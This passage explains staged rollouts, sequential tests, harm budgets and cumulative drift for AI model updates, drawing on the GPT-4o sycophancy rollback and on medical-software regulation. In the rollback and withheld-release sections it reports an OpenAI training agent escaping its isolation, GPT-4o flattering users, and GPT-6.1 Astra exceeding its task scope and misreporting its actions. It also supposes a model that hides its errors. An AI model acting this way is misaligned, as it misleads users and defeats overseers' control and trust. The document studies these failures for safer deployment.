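The remedy is to assign everyone who shares a memory or workspace to the same model. But conversations within a team tend to succeed or fail together, so each one adds less information. If each team has m conversations and the correlation between outcomes within a team is ρ, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many conversations. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.02, that is almost twice as many.

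Assigning users to the new model at random also matters. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns. Choosing customers this way can keep a model from people who might misuse it, but approved customers may use the model differently from everyone else, so their results are a poor forecast for the full release.

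### How long a stage has to last

Suppose the predecessor fails in a share p₁ of conversations and the developer wants to detect a rise to p₂. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of conversations needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The table assumes a service with a million conversations each day, so a 1% share gives the candidate 10,000 a day.

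| Failure rate, predecessor → candidate | Conversations per group | Days at a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% → 1.5% | 7,700 | 0.8 |
| 0.10% → 0.15% | 78,000 | 8 |
| 0.01% → 0.02% | 235,000 | 24 |
| 0.01% → 0.015% | 785,000 | 78 |

If a failure is ten times rarer, detecting the same relative increase takes ten times as long. Having a tenth of the traffic has the same effect. A company with 10,000 conversations a day would need more than two years to detect the rise from 0.10% to 0.15% if the new model handled 1% of them, but 16 days if it handled 50%. A small company therefore has to expose a large share of its users to the new model, accept a weaker test or rely more on testing before release.

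The formula assumes groups of equal size. When the candidate has a 1% share, the predecessor's group is 99 times larger, so the developer can estimate the predecessor's failure rate much more precisely. If the developer uses all of that data, the candidate needs only about 36,000 to 47,000 conversations, depending on the test, which takes four to five days. Both groups' data must come from the same days, because users ask for different things on weekdays and weekends.

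### Checking results as they arrive

Developers want to stop a bad release without waiting eight days, but an ordinary significance test has its stated false alarm rate only if the developer runs it once. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and with 100 checks it is about 37%. A developer who keeps checking will often roll back a harmless update and spend days looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

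If the developer plans ten checks in advance, testing each at about the 1% level keeps the overall chance of a false positive near 5%. This requires at most about 30% more conversations. Sequential tests allow any number of checks.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) developed such a test for Netflix in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. Engineers there had been repeating tests meant to be run once, to catch faults early. The new test compares the whole distribution of a measurement, such as the time a film takes to start. A new version could leave the average unchanged but make the slowest starts much slower, which matters most to users with bad connections.

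The method draws a band around each version's distribution, in which the true distribution should lie. If the bands fail to overlap anywhere, the versions differ. For a single check of n measurements, with an accepted chance s of error, the half-width of the band is

√( ln(2/s) / (2n) )

For a band that stays valid however often the developer looks, Lindon and colleagues use

0.85 · √( (ln ln(e·n) + 0.8 · ln(1612/s)) / n )

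With n = 10,000 and s = 5%, these give 1.4 and 2.8 percentage points. The developer needs about 42,000 measurements instead of 10,000 to make the second band as narrow as the single-check band.

In return, the release can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. In one Netflix release, the test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped films from playing on some devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. The older approach would have taken 30 minutes or more.

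The test can also stop without finding a problem, once the bands show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer chooses. This is a better reason to continue the rollout than the absence of an alarm, because a short test can't meet this condition.

An agent's developer shouldn't expect results in seconds. Netflix users start films all the time, and a computer can tell at once whether a film has started, but a bad refund may take days to discover. The bands also don't adjust for how rare an event is. Using them to rule out a difference of 0.05 percentage points in a failure rate would take about 140 million conversations per group, even with a single check. For rare failures, the developer needs a sequential test designed for rates or for the time between failures. Lindon and colleagues use the second kind of test for error counts, and note that it is slow when events are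 infrequent.

### Letting past results set the next share

Most companies choose their steps by rule of thumb. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, calculate them from a budget for harm. The harm of a release is the total difference between the outcomes of users who got the new version and the outcomes they would have had with the old one. The developer sets a budget B and a small probability δ, and the method chooses each stage so that

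P(total harm stays within B) ≥ 1 − δ

It does this by dividing δ among the stages. If each stage has at most a probability Δ of using up the remaining budget, the budget lasts through T stages with probability at least (1 − Δ)^T. For δ = 5% and ten stages, Δ is about 0.5%. Before each stage, the method estimates the new version's effect from the results so far and finds the largest group of users for which the probability of using up the remaining budget is at most Δ. It stops at half of all users, where the comparison between the versions is most precise.

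As a simplified example, suppose a developer has a budget of 20 wrongful refunds for one stage and thinks the candidate might make one in 1% of conversations. The candidate could then handle about 1,400 conversations with a 5% chance of exceeding the budget. With a million conversations a day, a 1% share would reach that number in less than four hours. If the stage produces only two wrongful refunds, the estimated rate falls and the next stage can be larger.

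In simulations with ten stages of 500 users, harm exceeded the budget in about 1.2% of runs, within the 5% that Li and colleagues allowed. This held for four kinds of outcome, including some with frequent extreme values. The method failed when the new version's effect got worse at every stage, because it chose each group using results that were already too optimistic. This could happen with an agent whose memory slowly fills with poor notes. The method also assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version another user gets, so it could fail in shared workspaces.

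Keeping part of the budget for later stages sometimes led to a faster release. In one simulation, the new version started out worse than the old one and then improved, as it might if engineers fixed faults between stages. A method that had used most of its budget early could not expand the release once the new version became good.

### How fast a rollback works

To roll back a model, developers have to notice the problem, decide what to do and switch the traffic. They can automate the last step, but the first two are often slower. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output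 within 35 seconds of an order. This doesn't shorten the time before someone gives the order, so automatic rollback triggers are worth having for the most serious failures.

Going back to the old model also requires that it still be available. In the AWS example, the service shuts down the old servers ten minutes after the update finishes, so going back later means starting them again. A developer who expects some faults to take days to appear should keep the old servers running longer, despite paying for both sets.

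After the developer switches traffic back to the predecessor, the candidate's notes remain in users' memories, and the predecessor will read them. The developer can avoid this by saving a copy of each user's memory before the stage begins, or by marking which model wrote each note.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o passed a test on a small number of users before the company released it to everyone. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

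The update generally did well in offline tests. In an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and compares the groups, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

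The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

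| Condition for continuing | Would it have stopped the update? |
|---|---|
| No rise in errors or delays | No, the model was working normally |
| Users rate the new version at least as highly | No, the early users liked it |
| Good scores on the existing offline tests | No, none of them measured sycophancy |
| A sycophancy score no worse than the predecessor's | Very probably |
| No release while expert testers have an unexplained concern | Yes, at the price of delaying some good updates |

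Testing with more users or for longer would not have fixed the condition on ratings, because if people prefer flattery, a larger test only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. A slower rollout would have reduced the number of people affected, but it might also have delayed the discovery of the problem, since the complaints that revealed it came after every user had the model.

OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its tests of deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block releases. It also promised to add tests of sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and publish the known limitations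 of even small updates. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld before release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before any of the public had the model. It was due in October and was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised task, and the other tested whether it reported its actions truthfully.

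The model had improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a task when it met an obstacle. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that developers have to find the right line between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. An overall score could have hidden the regression, just as an average hides negative flips. OpenAI found the regression because it compared the two models on each behaviour separately, which it had not done for sycophancy in 2025.

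A canary release would have been a poor way to find this fault. Suppose the predecessor makes a serious mistake in 0.10% of tasks and users notice half of these mistakes. The candidate makes serious mistakes in 0.15% of tasks but hides them better, so users notice only a quarter. The complaint rate then falls from 0.05% to about 0.04%, and the worse model looks better. To measure such failures in live use, the developer has to check the agent's tool calls against what it told the user.

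OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a longer sequence that begins before any customer has access. A model moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, both the model and its safeguards have to pass a review before each move, and OpenAI may pause training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

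Internal deployment works like a canary release with employees as the first users. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying employees' coding sessions. The model then leaves its isolated research environment, and staff try it on real work. Before a public release, the company reviews the warnings its monitors raised during internal use.

Employees are few and easy to reach, and they know the model is unfinished. But they aren't a random sample of the public. Internal use is also risky because the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, so a bad run could do more damage than one in an ordinary chat. OpenAI therefore monitors all internal use of its frontier models and by default requires staff who use its coding agent to run a program that checks risky actions. When an earlier long-running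 model misbehaved at this stage, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved better in use.

The company decides how strict these conditions are. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A preset condition is a weak safeguard if the organisation that wants to release the model can also relax the condition.

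### How much harm a small share prevents

A rollback can't recall an email, recover money from a fraudster or restore a database that has no backup. Actions like these need a safeguard before they happen, such as asking the user to confirm the action or delaying it long enough for someone to cancel.

A short stage also can't reveal slow harms. If an assistant makes people dependent on it over six months, a two-week canary release will show only that they use it more, which may look like success. The developer can keep a small random group on the predecessor for months after the release and then compare them with users of the new model. This requires running both models, and it detects the harm only after most users have experienced it.

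Some failures happen only when two agents that both run the candidate deal with each other, as when one negotiates a price and the other accepts it. If agents meet at random and a share α of them run the candidate, both agents run it in α² of meetings. At α = 1%, that is one meeting in 10,000, so eight days at this stage produce only as many such meetings as about 70 seconds of a full release. Developers can better look for these failures by testing groups of candidates together in a simulation.

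Other failures happen only under conditions that may not occur during the stage, such as the end of a tax year or an outage of an outside service. Even if conditions never change, the 3/n rule also applies, so 78,000 conversations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about 4 in 100,000.

The reply to these objections is that a small share still limits how many people a bad candidate can affect before anyone knows about it. The size of this benefit depends on delays. If the developer needs n conversations to detect a problem, the service handles N conversations a day, and it takes d days after that to finish the rollback, the candidate handles about

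n + α · N · d

conversations in total. The first term doesn't depend on α, because a larger share gathers the same evidence faster. The second is where a small share helps.

Suppose failures rise from 0.10% to 0.15%, and the rollback starts after the candidate has handled n = 78,000 conversations. The service handles a million conversations a day, and the rollback takes two days, roughly the time OpenAI took with GPT-4o after seeing the problem. At a 1% share, the candidate handles about 98,000 conversations in total and causes about 49 extra failures. If it serves everyone, it handles about 2.1 million and causes about 1,040. With an instant rollback, it would cause about 39 extra failures in both cases.

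A staged rollout helps more when nobody has a test for the problem and the problem takes days to recognise. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If OpenAI had held the GPT-4o update at 1% of users until it understood what was wrong, at most about 5 million people would have used the update in a given week.

This limit applies to the number of users, not necessarily to the amount of harm. One agent that releases malware can hurt people who have never used the service. If each conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such an event, there is a 7.5% chance of one during a stage of 78,000 conversations, compared with 63% on the first day of a full release. But there is also a 92.5% chance that the stage passes without incident and the developer then releases the model to everyone.

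## Preventing many small updates from adding up

Once a candidate policy serves every user, the developer usually compares the next candidate with it. Each policy can then be close to the one before it, even if the latest is far from the first.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks and the developer updates it every month. Each candidate has to pass a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that its success rate is less than a set margin below that of a comparison model. If the margin is one percentage point and the comparison is always with last month's model, twelve updates can all pass and still lower the success rate by up to twelve points, to 78%. More precise tests wouldn't help, because all twelve results could be correct. Relative margins compound, so if each update may raise the failure rate by 10% of its current value, twelve updates can more than triple it.

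### Which distances add up

Total variation distance gives a limit for the whole series. If P₀ is the first policy and P₁₂ the policy after twelve updates, then

TV(P₀, P₁₂) ≤ TV(P₀, P₁) + TV(P₁, P₂) + … + TV(P₁₁, P₁₂)

The change in any event's probability over a series of updates is the sum of its changes at each update, and no single change can exceed that update's total variation distance. Twelve updates with distances of at most 0.01 each can therefore raise any event's probability by at most 12 percentage points. This limit is weak for rare failures, since it would allow a deletion rate of 0.01% to rise to about 12%.

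This rule does not hold for KL divergence. For the 200 small updates that took the shopping agent from asking before 90% of purchases to asking before 10%, the total variation distances add up to 0.8, exactly the distance between the first and last agents. The KL divergences add up to only about 0.009 nats, roughly a two-hundredth of the 1.76 nats between those two agents. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so splitting a large change into many small ones shrinks the sum.

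A developer who has only KL figures can convert them to limits on total variation distance, which is never more than √(KL/2). For example, an update with a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats has a total variation distance of at most 0.01. The developer can then add up these limits across updates.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug passes as long as it is not much worse than the last one. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue that the risk is greater for software, which is faster and easier to change than a drug.

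They simulated software that decides whether a patient has a disease. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. The maker proposes a new model each period. An update is acceptable if it is no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one. The table shows the final specificity and sensitivity under six approval rules, averaged over 50 runs.

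| Approval rule | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals rise, then fall and rise in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% / 78.8% | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Accept everything | No better than chance | 71.2% / 71.1% |
| Compare with the last approved model | 71.9% / 71.5% | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.8% / 77.9% | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals (BAC) | 78.1% / 77.8% | 79.9% / 79.9% |
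| Limit bad approvals relative to proven improvements (BABR) | 78.2% / 77.7% | 79.9% / 79.9% |

In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Each update is acceptable by itself, but two in a row leave both measures 1.25 points lower. A maker could propose such a series with good intentions, for instance to make the software cheaper or simpler. When the rule compared each proposal only with the last approved model, bio-creep occurred consistently. About nine updates passed, and both measures ended about seven points below their starting values.

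Comparing proposals with the first model prevented most of that decline but did badly in the second simulation. Once the software had improved, a proposal could be much worse than the current model and still pass the comparison with the first, so the software lost much of its improvement.

BAC and BABR compare each proposal with every model approved so far, from the oldest to the newest, and stop at the first failure. BAC also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 periods. An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved one. Each set of tests uses part of this allowance, and that part becomes available again once the tests fall outside the 15-period window. BABR adds to the allowance whenever a model proves better than the last benchmark, which is the last model proven to be an improvement. In the first simulation, neither rule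 made a bad approval, while the rule that compares proposals with the last approved model made up to 1.2 per 15 periods on average.

This control delays good updates. When the maker retrained the same model on more and more data, specificity averaged 85.8% over the whole run with BAC or BABR, compared with 87.9% with the comparison to the last model and 92.8% when every update passed. Still, refusing all updates was much worse, at 68.8%.

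BAC also failed when the models' relative performance kept changing, because it approved some proposals that looked better for a while but were worse on average. Specificity ended at 63%, compared with 77% for software that never changed. Feng and colleagues add that no such rule can limit errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

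### Choosing what to compare with

A developer can compare a candidate with the last model, a fixed older model or a written standard of behaviour.

| Comparison | What it protects | What it blocks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last model | Whatever current users rely on, against a sudden loss | Large changes, including trade-offs that most users would accept | Slow decline |
| Fixed older model | The level that model reached | Changes to old habits that users no longer want | Loss of later improvements |
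| Written standard | Stated limits, such as one deleted database in 10,000 runs | A candidate that misses a limit, even if it is better than the deployed model | Anything the standard doesn't mention, and any decline that stops short of a limit |

A written standard doesn't drift when models do, but it covers only the behaviours someone thought to include. OpenAI's release tests for the GPT-4o update, for example, left out sycophancy.

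A fixed model goes out of date as tasks and users change. Suppose it completed 90% of requests when it was new but completes only 80% of today's, which involve longer documents and new tools. The current model completes 93% of today's requests. If the developer compares a candidate with the fixed model on today's requests and allows a one-point drop, the candidate can pass at 79%, far below what users now expect. If the developer keeps the old requests, the threshold stays at 89%, but the test covers work that few people still ask for. A limit on distance from the old model's behaviour would also penalise the candidate for using the new tools at all.

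According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical regulator, the NMPA, requires a new review if a maker retrains its software on new data and the performance difference from the last registered version is statistically significant. Small changes can't add up without limit under this rule, because the baseline changes only when the maker registers a new version. But a small test can miss a large change. If the maker tests each version on a separate set of 500 cases and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, the difference will be significant only about a third of the time. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem because too little data makes it harder to pass.

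The developer can also require several comparisons at once. In the monthly example, a candidate might have to score within one point of the last model, within two points of the best model so far, and above 85%. On unchanged tasks, twelve updates could then lower the score by at most two points. But more good candidates would fail. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of the three comparisons, its chance of passing all of them could be as low as 40%.

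### Where each round of training starts

The same choice arises in training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, they collected preferences between the latest policy's replies, trained a new reward model on those preferences, and then trained a policy to score well on that reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges, and its scores were treated as the true reward.

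They started each round's policy from the original fine-tuned model, from the policy the last round had produced, or from an average of weights:

start of round k = (1 − α) · start of round k−1 + α · policy trained in round k−1

Starting from the original model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round learned to exploit the reward model early on and never recovered. Their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Results from the averaged model improved steadily but didn't catch up with those from the original model, and averaging couldn't fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

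Averaging slows drift but doesn't stop it. With α = 0.5, the original model's direct share of the starting weights falls to 50% in the second round, 25% in the third and 12.5% in the fourth. The KL penalty didn't keep the averaged policies near the original model, because in each round it penalized distance from that round's starting policy. By the fourth round, the averaged policies were already far from the original model when training began.

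Restarting has a drawback too, since it discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds. The best results came from restarting the policy but training the reward model on all the preferences collected so far, so a developer can keep using the earlier preferences without keeping the old policy weights. Averaging did better with a 160-million-parameter reward model, and Wolf and colleagues think it might catch up after more rounds. All these models were very small and the KL penalty was weak, so the ranking could differ for a large model under a stricter penalty.

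### Planning when to update

A developer can also reduce the risk by updating less often. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) considers an organisation that trains a new candidate each period and must decide in advance when to deploy one. The organisation sets a limit on the expected number of updates that make performance worse, and looks for the schedule with the highest average performance within that limit.

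The method represents a schedule as a path through a graph. Each period is a point, and an extra point marks the end. A link from i to j means that the organisation deploys candidate i in period i and replaces it in period j. The link contributes the expected performance of candidate i over the periods it serves, and uses an amount of budget equal to the probability that candidate j is worse than candidate i. The link to the end point uses no budget because no update follows it. A program works through the points in order, recording the best performance achievable at each point for each amount of budget used. The organisation estimates the links' values from past training runs.

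For example, suppose there are four periods and the candidates' expected success rates are 80%, 84%, 86% and 88%. Each candidate's actual rate varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Replacing a model with one expected to be two points better lowers the actual success rate 20% of the time. The chance is 5% for a four-point gap and under 1% for a six-point gap. The table lists every schedule.

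| Path | Updates in periods | Average success rate | Expected worsening updates | The same with twice the variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→5 | None | 80.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1→4→5 | 4 | 82.0% | Under 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1→3→5 | 3 | 83.0% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1→2→5 | 2 | 83.0% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1→3→4→5 | 3 and 4 | 83.5% | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 1→2→4→5 | 2 and 4 | 84.0% | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 1→2→3→5 | 2 and 3 | 84.0% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
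| 1→2→3→4→5 | 2, 3 and 4 | 84.5% | 0.45 | 0.88 |

With a budget of 0.10, the best schedule updates in periods 2 and 4. Updating every period would add only half a point of performance and more than quadruple the risk. If the variation doubles, only a single update in period 4 fits the budget.

Noisier improvements require longer waits because waiting increases the expected gain relative to the noise. In Zhou and colleagues' theory, the gain grows in proportion to the waiting time h and the noise in proportion to √h, so doubling the noise means waiting about four times as long for the same confidence. Over a long series of updates, the wait grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/budget, so each tenfold cut in the budget adds about the same amount to the wait.

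In one simulation with clear improvements and a budget of 0.01, the method achieved 82% of the gain from updating every period, compared with 53% for the best fixed interval.

The budget also limits accumulated drift. If the expected number of worsening updates is at most 0.10, there is at least a 90% chance that no update makes average performance worse, and then the final model can't be worse than the first. Several of the assumptions behind this are doubtful for language-model agents:

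- The organisation needs many past training runs that resemble the next one. A developer of large models has few, and often changes the training method between them.
- Candidates must improve on average over time, and the population they serve must stay the same.
- Deployment must not affect later training data, although developers often train on feedback from users of the deployed model.
- A single number must capture performance. The method counts worsening updates without regard to their size, so a loss of 0.1 points uses as much of the budget as a disaster.

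The schedule also does not depend on test results, because the organisation fixes it before training the candidates. A developer could use the schedule to decide when to consider an update and still reject any candidate that fails its tests.

### How rules handle repeated updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices agree on future changes in advance. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency reviews a plan for these changes together with the device. The plan describes the specific changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their benefits and risks. The maker can then introduce each change in the plan without applying again. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues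 Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) is final but not binding, as the agency stated when it first issued the text in December 2024. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finalised principles for adopting these plans elsewhere, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

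A plan limits the changes a maker can make, but how well it prevents drift depends on which earlier version each update must be compared with. If the maker only has to show that each version is close to the last, bio-creep can still happen. A developer of a general-purpose agent would also struggle to describe specific changes in advance, because one training run can alter thousands of behaviours. The FDA (2026) is still asking how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses.

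The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers severe risks from the most advanced models, such as large cyberattacks and loss of human control. It requires less of a developer whose model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk, the reference model must either have been through a full assessment that found the risk acceptable or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risk is unacceptable.

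The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant quick tests are no higher than the reference's, apart from negligible differences and small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, is likely to raise the risk materially.

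A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

A more capable successor will often fail the second condition, so the provision mainly suits smaller models. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of assessing Anthropic's Opus model in full and then doing little extra for its smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku. The requirement for a full assessment should also prevent long chains in which each model is merely similar to the last. Although the code isn't explicit about this, a model that skipped parts of the assessment would not seem to qualify as a reference.

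Small changes to one model can also trigger a new assessment under the code. The developer has to redo the assessment if changes materially undermine its earlier case that the risks are acceptable. If such a change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing it. The developer therefore has to check the model against the last documented case, however many small updates have followed. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. But these rules concern severe risks to society, so they wouldn't stop an agent from gradually becoming less reliable about asking before it buys something.

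The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the Commission has accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

### Becoming the next trusted predecessor

A developer can release a candidate without making it the new reference, so the reference can change less often than the released model. If monthly releases must stay within two points of a reference that changes once a year, they can lose at most two points a year. To prevent even that loss, the developer can require each new reference to be better than the old one, as Feng and colleagues do for their benchmarks.

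Before a candidate becomes the next trusted predecessor, it should meet these conditions:

- **Its own record.** The candidate has worked for real users with the prompts, tools and memory that it will keep.
- **A proven improvement.** It does better than the current reference on today's tasks. Showing a rise in success from 90% to 91% takes about 13,500 tasks per model.
- **No large loss for any group.** Its results stay within the margin for each important skill and type of user, compared with the best earlier model as well as the last.
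- **Absolute limits on serious failures.** The upper bound on the rate of each serious failure is within its limit.

The developer can still deploy a candidate that meets the limits without beating the reference, but should keep comparing later candidates with the older model.
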